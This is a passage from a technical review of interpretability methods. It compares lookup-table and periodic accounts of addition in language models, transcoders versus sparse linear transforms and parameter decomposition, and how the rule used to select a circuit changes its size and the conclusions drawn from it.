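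The pattern in 36 + 59 also holds for other addition problems. The fixed connections between features active on addition prompts show the same progression from single numbers to lookup-table features to sums. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

### Replacing table entries with transforms

Later in 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, from the same team, argued in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the lookup table is partly a product of the method, because transcoders "shatter" a computation into extremely small pieces. They accept that the table is accurate in a sense, but they think it misses how the model arranges numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark had proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by turning it. If so, one simple transformation can replace many table entries.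 Lindsey and colleagues also object that a transcoder would need an astronomical number of features to capture everything a model computes in this way.

Their alternative replaces an MLP with a *sparse mixture of linear transforms*, or MOLT:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

The first factor is a gate that determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The second multiplies the residual stream by a low-rank matrix $U_tV_t$, so the vector the transform writes depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder feature also has a gate, but its gate only scales a fixed vector.

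A transform has no fixed output vector, so it can't be a node in an attribution graph the way a transcoder feature can. Lindsey and colleagues intend it to be used with a second decomposition that provides the nodes, such as SAEs before and after the MLP. Each edge is then labeled with the transforms that contributed to it.

In these units, an addition circuit could look like the following invented example. Suppose the model stores a number's final digit as a position on a circle, with the ten digits 36° apart. One transform is active whenever the second number ends in 9, and its matrix rotates the first number's position by 9 × 36° = 324°. A 6 starts at 216° and ends at 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. The graph would have an edge from "first number ends in 6" to "sum ends in 5", labeled "add 9". The same transform turns 7 into 6 and 8 into 7, so ten transforms, one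 for each final digit of the second number, can replace all 100 table entries.

The published scores favour MOLTs, but they are averages over text and are not specific to addition. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that even the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Comparing at equal L0 somewhat favours MOLTs, because L0 counts a transform of rank 512 as one part even though it can write in 512 directions. But MOLTs also did better at equal parameter counts. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians matched the original MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did, and larger transcoders matched it less closely than smaller ones.

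Adding transforms to a graph may not make it easier to understand. The smallest transforms in the Haiku runs had rank 32, while rotating a position on one circle requires only rank 2, so a transform labelled "add 9" could do much more than its label describes. Lindsey and colleagues found it harder to work out what a transform does than to work out when it is active. Some transforms also seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried the effect of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

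### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, arrived at a periodic account without training a dictionary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle in which it represents the months. When the team took the part of the activations that holds the result in a month question and inserted it into a sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month.

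They used *distributed alignment search* to find where this happens. This method trains a small set of directions so that swapping the activations along them between two prompts also swaps one quantity, such as the sum. At the last token, the two inputs were available just before the MLP in layer 18, and the sum just after it. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they then found 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, whose output vectors lay largely within the 16 directions that hold the sum.

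Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 14, 24 and 34. It also writes to directions that represent the sum with the same period. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* similarly reports that neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 often affected the output with the same period.

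Waves can add numbers because of two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b$$

On the circle of ten digits, 6 lies at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 9 lies at 324°, with coordinates (0.81, −0.59). Multiplying and combining these coordinates according to the identities gives (−1, 0), the position of 5, without a step that detects the specific pair "6 and 9".

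Llama's neurons are well suited to this because its MLPs are *gated*. Neuron $i$ has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation is

$$a_i=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero. A neuron can therefore multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other, which a transcoder feature can't do. Two neurons with opposite signs can multiply exactly, because $\text{SiLU}(z)-\text{SiLU}(-z)=z$. The identities contain four products, so eight idealised neurons, two per product, would be enough to add any two positions on a circle. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 real neurons read mainly one input through $g_i$ and mainly the other through $u_i$, but in plain sums all of them mix the two.

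Circles of different sizes make the answer more precise. For each possible final digit of 6 + 9, the table lists the cosine of its angle from the correct answer on three circles.

| Final digit | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −2.12 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.50 |
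| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The circle of ten alone barely favours 5 over 4 and 6, but the three circles together give 5 a clear lead. Feucht and colleagues removed one circle by setting the two period-2 neurons to zero on the month questions, and probability moved to neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse. The longer periods help with the tens digit. On a circle of 100, 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart, so that circle mainly gives a number's approximate size.

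The ablations are strong evidence that these neurons matter. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 94.6% to 24.1%. Keeping the 28 and setting every other neuron in the layer to zero gave 86.4%. Most of the new errors were on sums of large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods. The steering results are weaker. To move the model to a chosen sum, the team had to make the waves ten times their natural size, and the method still worked much better on some prompts than on others. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion post to the study, acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete.

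### The same layer through transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked the same layer with three per-layer transcoders. They selected features whose output vectors lie largely within the directions that hold the sum, the same rule Feucht and colleagues had used for neurons. This gave 48, 87 and 50 features from dictionaries of about 33,000, 131,000 and 262,000. The features covered the same periods as the neurons, and most had output vectors close to those of individual neurons.

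They ran their ablations on the dictionary that gave 87 features. Of these, 63 were closely aligned with neurons and 24 less so.

| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |
| the 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| the other 24 features | no noticeable change |

In their summary, Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the fall to 30.6% to the neuron-aligned features, but their detailed results show that it required removing all 87 features. Removing only the 63 closely aligned features causes a loss of 19 percentage points, and removing only the other 24 causes almost none, but removing both groups causes a loss of 64 points. The 24 must therefore contribute something once the 63 are gone, which makes it harder to dismiss them as artefacts of incomplete training, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do.

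The two groups may partly duplicate each other, so the model can still add if either remains. Or the model may still add after a moderate loss but fail quickly beyond that point. Doubling the strength of the intervention on the 63 features lowered accuracy to 43.7%, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. Either way, the aligned features are the only group with a clear effect of its own, but 30.6% does not measure that effect.

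These ablations also don't show that the transcoder adds in the same way as the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted each feature's contribution from the real MLP's output. When a feature's output vector is nearly parallel to a neuron's, this is close to turning down the neuron itself. The results therefore confirm that the transcoder's directions are right and its activations roughly right. Across the grid of possible sums, the activations of closely aligned features correlated with those of their neurons at 0.78 on average. A neuron-aligned feature reads approximately the sum or difference of the neuron's two input vectors, so it adds signals that the neuron multiplies, which may be one reason the correlation isn't higher.

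### Do the accounts conflict?

Only some of these comparisons hold the model fixed.

| Comparison | Same model? | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CLT lookup table and periodic neurons | no: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B | two accounts of addition |
| MOLTs and transcoders | yes, within each test | reconstruction error and Jacobians |
| Neurons and per-layer transcoder features | yes: layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B | parts used for addition |

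The neuron and transcoder accounts of Llama seem to describe one mechanism in nearly the same units. The accounts of Haiku and Llama agree at a coarser level, in that both models combine precise information about the final digit with less precise information about size. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar point about Kantamneni and Tegmark's work, and described their own features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They also found exceptions, such as features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which can't be described simply as waves.

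The final digits are harder to reconcile, partly because a table and a set of waves can look alike. The feature "_6 + _9" is periodic, since it responds the same way when either number increases by ten. A spike at every number ending in 5 is also a sum of waves, with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Finding periodic outputs therefore doesn't rule out a table. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports periods of around 2, 2½, 5 and 10 in the outputs of both attention and MLPs. That list lacks 3⅓, which is slight evidence against an exact table. Feucht and colleagues tested only whole-number periods, so they could not have found 2½ or 3⅓.

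The neurons are better evidence. An entry in a lookup table of final digits is active for one pair in 100, while many of Llama's neurons respond in broad waves. The transcoders trained on that layer reproduced these waves, and none had enough features in the relevant directions for a complete table of 100 pairs. Training a transcoder therefore doesn't always split addition into separate table entries.

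Haiku's lookup table may come from the cross-layer design, from a much larger dictionary with room for narrow features, or from Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the lookup features partly to the model's architecture, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. Llama's neurons can multiply. A model whose neurons can't multiply needs more intermediate steps, and some of those steps could look like table entries even in a perfectly faithful circuit.

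### Separating a table from a periodic code

Ablating more CLT features wouldn't show which account is right. Switching off "_6 + _9" can only change answers to sums that activate it, so the damage would look like a missing table entry regardless of how the model adds. A fair test has to change something in the original model that both accounts include, such as how strongly it represents one of the two numbers.

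Questions about hours in Llama would be a good place to try this. Just before layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could change either the starting hour or the number of hours to add without changing the other, with more than 95% accuracy. The two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate. A researcher could halve the starting hour's signal on the circle of ten without changing its direction, and measure the layer's output on that circle. If the neurons multiply the two signals, the output should shrink by roughly half and still point to the correct digit, whatever the number of hours to add.

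A table entry would respond differently because it adds the two signals and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose each matching digit contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.6, so one match isn't enough. Halving one signal reduces the total from 2 to 1.5, which switches the entry off completely. Turning the signal halfway between two digits would be a less decisive test, since neighbouring table entries might overlap and blend their answers much as a wave would.

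Explaining the difference from Haiku would also require training CLTs of several sizes on Llama 3.1 8B and tracing 36 + 59 through each. If "_6 + _9" features appear in layer 18, where the model's own neurons use waves, the CLT has introduced the lookup table. If they appear only in the largest dictionaries, that would support Lindsey and colleagues' claim that transcoders shatter the computation as they grow. If they don't appear at all, it becomes more likely that Haiku and Llama add their final digits differently.

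## A pronoun prediction: one decomposition, two ways of selecting the circuit

The comparisons so far used a different decomposition for each circuit, and often a different rule for selecting parts. Braun and colleagues built two circuits for the same prediction from a single decomposition of one small model, changing mainly the selection rule. One circuit has 150 parts and the other has 6.

The prompt is "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Each circuit predicts "her" when the rest of the model is off, but their results differ when other parts are still partly on.

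### Parts that can go in any combination

The method is the parameter decomposition described in the first section, which Braun and colleagues call *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). It gives each rank-one subcomponent a causal importance $g$ at each position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The most relevant requirement here is that any set of subcomponents that includes the important ones gives the model's output.

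This is stricter than requiring the same output when all the unimportant parts are removed. In an invented example, a model chooses between "her" and "his". Part A adds 3 to the logit of "her". Part C adds 6 to the logit of "his", and part D subtracts 6 from it.

| Parts kept | Logit of "her" | Logit of "his" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and D | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
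| A and C | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| A and D | 3 | −6 | over 0.99 |

A researcher who only removes C and D together will conclude that neither matters, but removing D alone changes the answer to "his". By VPD's standard, both are important because the model's answer depends on C and D cancelling each other.

VPD tests partial removals too, because each subcomponent's mask can lie anywhere between $g$ and 1:

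$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

With $W'(m)=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top$ as the masked version of each weight matrix, the reconstruction loss over $B$ texts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\Big(f(x_b\mid W),\;f\big(x_b\mid W'_b(m)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ gives the model's predicted probabilities, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. (The leftover matrix $\Delta$ has a mask as well, with its importance fixed at 0.)

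Trying every combination of masks is infeasible, so training uses both random masks and masks chosen by an adversary. The adversary uses gradient ascent to search for values of $r$ that maximize the loss.

Random masks can miss a serious problem because the effects of many parts tend to average out. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant parts affect the logit of "his", with 50 each raising it by 0.2 and 50 each lowering it by 0.2. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.6, but keeping the 50 parts that raise it and removing the 50 that lower it shifts it by 10.

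The four-layer test model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Braun and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. The original model's average prediction loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent fully on and $\Delta$ left out, the loss was 2.72, so the subcomponents add up to nearly the same model. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and 2.99 with the importances as masks. The original model reached 2.99 after about 9% of its training, so the decomposition loses a fair amount of the model's ability even before anyone prunes it for one prompt.

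### The princess graphs

The trained importances identify the subcomponents needed to predict every token in a text. To explain only "her" after "lost", Braun and colleagues froze the subcomponents and fitted new importances to this one prompt, minimising

$$-\log p_{\text{masked}}(\text{her})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}$ penalises importances above zero and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The subcomponents that kept some importance became the nodes of the graph.

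They did this under two rules. Adversarial pruning computes the first term with random masks and with masks from four steps of adversarial search. Plain pruning uses the importances as masks, so a subcomponent with importance 0 is always off. They then tested both graphs under each kind of masking.

| Circuit | Parts | Plain masking | Random masking | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned with the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
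| Pruned without it | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The unmasked model's probability, for comparison, is 0.586.

The six parts form two pathways. The first seems to carry the fact that a princess is female. It starts at "princess" and runs through two subcomponents of the layer-0 MLP to a value subcomponent in layer 3's attention, which determines what information moves to later positions. An output subcomponent of the same attention layer then writes this information at "lost" and makes "her" more likely. The second pathway starts at "lost", where a subcomponent in the layer-2 MLP that is active mainly on verbs feeds another that makes an object pronoun more likely.

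The large graph's two strongest pathways are almost the same as those in the small graph. Removing the layer-3 output subcomponent from the original model changes the top prediction to "his", which is further evidence for the first pathway. The small graph therefore shows something real about how the model predicts "her". A reader who saw only this graph would find it clear and probably believe it.

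But the six-part circuit leaves out how the model finds the word "princess". None of the six parts belongs to a query or key matrix, the matrices that determine which positions a head attends to. Under plain masking, every attention score in layer 3 should therefore be zero, and each head should divide its attention equally among "The", "princess" and "lost". A third of the signal from "princess" still gets through, which is evidently enough for the circuit to give the right answer. The large graph includes a key subcomponent at "princess" that is active on almost every token, and Braun and colleagues conclude that the model finds the word through a general tendency to attend to the previous token.

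It also leaves out the parts that suppress competing words, as part D does in the invented example. Braun and colleagues explain that the six parts are enough to make "her" likely but don't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. Under plain masking those pathways are off, so nothing has to suppress them. Adversarial masking can turn on the parts that favour other words while leaving off the parts that suppress them, and the probability of "her" then falls almost to zero.

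The six parts are therefore sufficient for the prediction, but not a complete account of it. Their sufficiency extends a little beyond the original prompt. On "The lady lost her crown", the same six parts at the same positions gave "her" a probability of 0.895 under plain masking and 0.275 under random masking.

Both circuits give "her" a higher probability (0.895 and 1.000) than the model does (0.586). They can't explain why the model gave it only 0.586, which is another sign that they are incomplete. The pruning objective encourages this because $-\log p$ is lowest when the probability is 1, so the fit improves whenever pruning removes a part that raises another word's probability. Braun and colleagues also describe a version of the objective that matches the model's whole set of probabilities at that position. It would penalise a circuit for giving "her" too high a probability, and would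 probably keep more of the parts that raise the probabilities of other words.

The two graphs also differ in the penalty $\lambda$, which was 0.09 for the large graph and 1.0 for the small one. A penalty eleven times as strong would shrink a graph under either selection rule, so the contrast between 150 and 6 overstates the effect of the adversary alone by an unknown amount. Pruning with random masks but no adversary gave a graph of 14 parts, which also left "her" below 0.0005 under adversarial masking.

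### Closing a bracket

A second case comes closer to isolating the rule, because the two penalties differ much less than in the princess case. On the prompt `<u,v>`, the model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning with a penalty of 0.05 left 158 subcomponents, and plain pruning with a penalty of 0.1 left 14.

Braun and colleagues also pruned the same prompt for a closing bracket directly after "u", a less likely prediction to which the model assigns a probability of 0.119. They used the adversary with a penalty of 0.1, and 162 subcomponents remained. Although this is a different prediction, the result suggests that doubling the penalty is unlikely to be what reduced the other graph to 14 subcomponents.

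The two graphs also suggest different mechanisms. In the small one, information about the opening bracket passes from the layer-0 MLP into layer 2's attention, and from there to late MLP subcomponents that promote the closing bracket. In the large one, attention in layer 1 first brings some of this information to "v", where it helps trigger a layer-2 query for an opening delimiter. The model therefore uses two attention layers in sequence, whereas the small graph suggests that one is enough.

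Ablations in the original model support the longer account. Removing layer 1's attention output subcomponents at "v" lowered the probability of the closing angled bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. This ablation probably disturbed more than the bracket, since the top prediction became the end of the document, at only 0.056. The equivalent ablation in layer 2 was more informative. It lowered the angled bracket's probability to 0.02 but raised the round one's from 0.079 to 0.279, which suggests that it removed information about the type of bracket but not about the need for a closing one.

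The masking rule affects ablation results as well as graph size. When Braun and colleagues removed the layer-1 output subcomponents from the 158-part graph, the closing bracket stayed at about 1.000 under plain masking but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masking. With plain masking alone, they would have concluded that layer 1 was unnecessary, although the model itself fails without it.

### Fixing the rule before comparing decompositions

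Anyone comparing VPD with transcoders on these prompts could reach opposite conclusions about which gives the simpler circuit. A 50-node transcoder graph would look more complicated than the 6-part princess graph but simpler than the 150-part one. The transcoder graph's size would also depend on a different rule, because Ameisen and colleagues keep nodes by their share of influence and don't test whether the others can be removed in any combination. A difference in size is weak evidence about two decompositions unless the researcher used the same selection rule for both.

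Braun and colleagues think the problem affects a large fraction of existing work that finds circuits by masking. The earlier study of how GPT-2 completes years shows how it could arise, because Hanna and colleagues corrupted everything outside their circuit at once. The model still scored highly, which is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but parts outside it could still matter if their effects cancelled when corrupted together.

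A researcher could apply the adversarial rule to a transcoder graph by letting a search choose a value for each pruned feature between zero and its usual activation. If the prediction failed, the researcher would add features back to the graph until the prediction held. The error terms would need masks too, or they could hide whatever the features missed. Both graphs would also need to treat attention the same way. A transcoder graph freezes the attention patterns, so it has no counterpart to the query and key subcomponents in a VPD graph. Freezing attention in the original model before pruning the VPD graph would make the two more comparable, but it would exclude the step that the small princess graph left out.

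### How VPD compares with transcoders

Braun and colleagues used overall scores to compare VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (PLTs and CLTs) trained on the same model. Their appendices on transcoders cover reconstruction, feature splitting and consistency between training runs, but do not compare a transcoder circuit with the princess or bracket circuit. It is therefore unknown whether a transcoder would find the same two pathways.

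The main comparison replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. VPD did better at a given sparsity under each of three ways of counting active parts. The first counts parts per module. The second counts parts per reconstructed MLP output, which accounts for each CLT feature writing to several layers and for VPD's two matrices per MLP. The third counts active parameters.

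This favours VPD because, unlike ordinary transcoders, it trains on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures. VPD also trained on far more text, about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each), compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

To remove the first advantage, the team also trained transcoders on the final predictions, in two main ways. With *clean inputs*, each transcoder receives the residual stream that the original model would have produced. With *propagated errors*, it receives a stream that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in prediction loss, where lower is better.

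| Method and training | Tested with propagated errors | Tested with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained with propagated errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| PLTs trained with clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | as low as 0.18 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer does best in every comparison. The best PLTs matched or beat it under the conditions they were trained for but did several times worse under the other conditions, and CLTs showed the same pattern. Braun and colleagues infer that a PLT trained with propagated errors learns both to imitate its own MLP and to compensate for errors from earlier layers. A feature that compensates for these errors could appear in a circuit even though it corresponds to nothing in the original model.

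This is a real advantage for VPD, but its training may explain part of it. Each training step masks a random selection of the weight matrices, so VPD was trained under conditions like those in both columns. Transcoders trained on a mixture of clean and error-filled inputs would be a fairer comparison. PLTs trained to replace one layer at a time partly provide that comparison. They had the smallest increase of any method when replacing a single layer, at 0.13 to 0.19, but the increase was 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four layers.

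The results on *feature splitting* bear more directly on circuits. Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones, as may have happened with the year features in Goodfire's CLT. Braun and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use. In PLTs and CLTs, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

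VPD resists splitting because of its masking rule. Suppose training divided one subcomponent into ten specialised copies, each able to produce the original's full output on its own kind of text. On any text, nine copies would be unimportant, so their masks could take any value. With all nine fully on, the group's output could be up to ten times the correct size, and the reconstruction loss would rise sharply.

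The team also checked for splitting by comparing output vectors between dictionaries of different sizes, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the features in a PLT with about 4,000 features, 57% had more than one match in a PLT with about 32,000. The figure was 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs, but this is weak evidence against splitting because VPD subcomponents often have no close match at all. Even between runs that differed only in their random seed, the best matches for VPD's output vectors had an average similarity of 0.48, just under the cut-off, compared with 0.81 for ordinary PLTs. The steady number of VPD subcomponents in use is much better evidence against splitting.

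### How much robustness to demand

If the adversary can choose any masks, almost everything counts as important. In a model with many overlapping circuits, each inactive circuit adds a little interference, and these effects normally cancel, like the 100 small effects on "his" described earlier. An unrestricted adversary can keep every piece that pushes one way and remove every piece that pushes the other, which would force circuits that contribute only noise into the graph.

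When Braun and colleagues evaluate the whole decomposition, they reduce this risk by making the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Masks that do damage on many texts probably exploit a systematic fault in the decomposition, not noise peculiar to one input. With a single prompt there is no batch, so they let the adversary control only the subcomponents that were already important somewhere on that prompt, and give the rest random masks.

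This restriction is weaker, so some of the 150 princess subcomponents may be in the graph only because they block noise on this one sentence. The count could also be too high because several rank-one subcomponents may belong to a single mechanism, and the adversary can remove one while keeping another, even if that combination is meaningless in the model. But the count could also be too low. The adversary's search took only four steps, yet it lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443, below the model's own 0.586. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the large graph is still missing something. A stronger adversary would probably require more subcomponents, so the count of 150 depends on how robust the circuit has to be.

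The decomposition as a whole is not very robust either. On a batch of 128 texts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67. These tests used the same masks across the batch, so noise in individual texts is unlikely to explain the failure. By the team's own reasoning, the failure points to faults in the decomposition, and they say they want it to be more robust.

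They don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone would actually make when studying or editing the model, and requiring the decomposition to withstand those. This is reasonable for editing, where the planned change is known. It is less helpful for comparing circuits, since two researchers with different plans could both follow the advice and prune to circuits of different sizes for the same prompt.

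Another objection concerns the requirement that the pieces sum to the weights. The leftover matrix $\Delta$ guarantees the sum itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the sum divides into pieces that each do a separate job. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, along directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ that are 120° apart, and a weight matrix multiplies everything by 5. It would be natural to give each feature its own piece, $5v_iv_i^\top$, which handles that feature correctly by itself. But the three pieces add up to too much:

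$$5v_1v_1^\top+5v_2v_2^\top+5v_3v_3^\top=\begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}\neq\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Scaling the pieces down by a third fixes the sum, but each piece then multiplies its own feature by only 3.3. VPD therefore can't describe this matrix as three separately removable parts. A transcoder can, because its weights don't have to sum to the model's.

In this example, the constraint arguably gives VPD the better answer. The third direction is minus the sum of the other two, so no change to the matrix could switch off one feature and leave the others intact. The model therefore has no separate mechanism for each feature. It is harder to judge which answer is better when several mechanisms share a neuron. Removing one changes the total input to the neuron's nonlinear function, which changes how the neuron responds to the others. VPD may then have to mark all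 of them as important together, while a transcoder could list them as separate features. It isn't known how common such sharing is in language models, so if a VPD circuit has one part where a transcoder circuit has three, either description could be closer to what the model does.

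## When a difference between two circuits is meaningful

Two circuits for the same behaviour almost never match exactly, and a mismatch doesn't always mean one of them is wrong. On Anthropic's Copenhagen prompt, seven nodes in the PLT graph became one in the CLT graph, but much of that change was probably only in how the same computation was drawn. To judge a difference, a researcher has to know what kind it is and how much the circuits would have differed anyway.

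### Labels, grain, connections and algorithm

The mildest differences are in labels, the words researchers attach to nodes. Goodfire labelled GPT-2's parity feature "opposites", but "familiar pairs" would fit phrases such as "pros and cons" just as well. The choice matters only if the two labels imply different activations, as they do on "salt and pepper", which is a familiar pair but not a pair of opposites.

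*Grain* is how finely a circuit divides something, for example whether it has seven Copenhagen nodes or one. The seven would be more than a finer description if some input activated one without the others and ablating that one had an effect of its own. If their activations always rise and fall together and they write the same content, replacing them with a single node loses no information.

Circuits with equivalent nodes can still differ in their connections. The small bracket circuit that Braun and colleagues found used one layer of attention, while the large one used two in series. To show that this difference is real, a researcher has to block the disputed route in the original model while changing the nodes as little as possible.

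Two circuits differ in *algorithm* if they represent the model as computing different intermediate quantities or combining them by different rules. For example, adding with a table of digit pairs is a different algorithm from adding with a set of waves, because weakening the signal from one digit should switch a table entry off but only shrink a wave.

The kinds of difference are easy to confuse. Replacing seven nodes with one changes the grain if the seven repeat each other, but changes the algorithm if one of them computes something the others don't. We can't yet classify the difference between the two licence circuits because we don't know whether Gemma uses verb form as a separate step.

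### A test on which the accounts disagree

A real difference between two circuits should change what happens in the original model under some conditions. The researcher looks for an intervention or a new input for which the two circuits predict different outcomes, writes down both predictions, and runs the original model. Running a replacement model instead would only show whether the graph is consistent with the dictionary it came from.

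In their work on pronouns, Braun and colleagues pruned "The prince lost his crown" as well as the princess prompt. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 here. Plain pruning again left six subcomponents, four of which carry information from "prince" to "lost". These four could detect a male noun and promote "his", or "his" could be the model's default, which it predicts unless something female overrides it. The activations fit either account, because the four are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

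On the princess prompt, a detector of male nouns should do little, whereas a default should still produce "his". When Braun and colleagues ran this prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt switched on, the model predicted "his", which favours the default account.

This result is weaker than it looks because most of the model was turned off. But ablating the princess pathway's layer-3 output subcomponent in the full model also produced "his". Neither test rules out a third account, in which the prince pathway responds to royalty. Testing the prompt "The teacher lost" would help distinguish the last two accounts, since a teacher is neither royal nor clearly male or female.

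Bayes' rule gives the strength of such a test. For accounts $A$ and $B$ and a result $r$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid r)}{P(B\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid A)}{P(r\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If $A$ gives the result a probability of 0.9 and $B$ gives it 0.3, then observing the result triples the odds of $A$ over $B$. If both give it 0.9, the odds stay the same, however striking the result. Steering Gemma's last-layer feature against the verbs it promotes was a weak test for this reason, since both circuits predicted the result.

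Sometimes no available test can distinguish two accounts of a circuit. One account may be too vague. For example, a researcher may have written that a group of features "helps" without predicting what would happen without it. The researcher should then make the account more precise before comparing it. In other cases, nobody can yet change the disputed quantity without disturbing others, so the question stays open. But if two accounts agree on every input and every possible intervention, they differ only as descriptions, and a researcher can choose whichever is easier to use.

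### New inputs or internal steps

The replies to Lange and colleagues' toy model of CLTs included a dispute over which tests should count. One reader suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs.

The lookup feature described in the licence section shows that such a test can work. It reproduces the network on $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$, where both give $i=1$. If all four inputs are doubled, the original network gives

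$$e=h=\text{ReLU}(2+2-1)=3,\qquad i=\text{ReLU}(3+3-1)=5$$

The lookup feature's weighted sum rises from 4 to 8, and with a decoder weight of 0.25 it writes $i=2$. A PLT whose features copied the five neurons would give 5, so we can detect the shortcut from the outputs alone.

Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should hold up on new inputs, but argued that faithfulness requires more. His example was two ways of multiplying that give the same answer on every input. Repeated addition works out 12 × 34 by adding up 34 twelves, while the school method works out 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 3 = 36, shifts the 36 to make 360, and adds 48 and 360.

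An intervention can distinguish two methods that give the same answer. When multiplying 12 by 34, repeated addition reaches 36 after adding three 12s, and the school method also produces 36 when it multiplies 12 by 3. If a researcher changes the 36 to 37 and lets the calculation continue, repeated addition gives 409, but the school method gives 418 because it multiplies the extra 1 by ten.

If two circuits give the same outputs through different steps, how much the difference matters depends on the purpose. Correct outputs are enough for someone who only wants to predict what an unmodified model will do, although nobody can try every input, and knowing the steps helps in choosing which ones to try. Someone who wants to edit the model or suppress an intermediate step also needs the steps to be right, because a circuit with the wrong steps can give wrong predictions after the change, even if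 its outputs were always right before.

### How much circuits differ when nothing should have changed

To interpret a difference between two methods' circuits, a researcher needs to know how much the circuits from a single method vary. One baseline is to retrain the same decomposition with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. Another is to keep the decomposition and trace a nearly identical prompt. If the circuits from two methods differ no more than those from two runs of the same method, the comparison provides no evidence that the methods give conflicting accounts of the model.

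Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of the random seed by training two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A matching algorithm then paired each feature in the first SAE with one in the second to maximize average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

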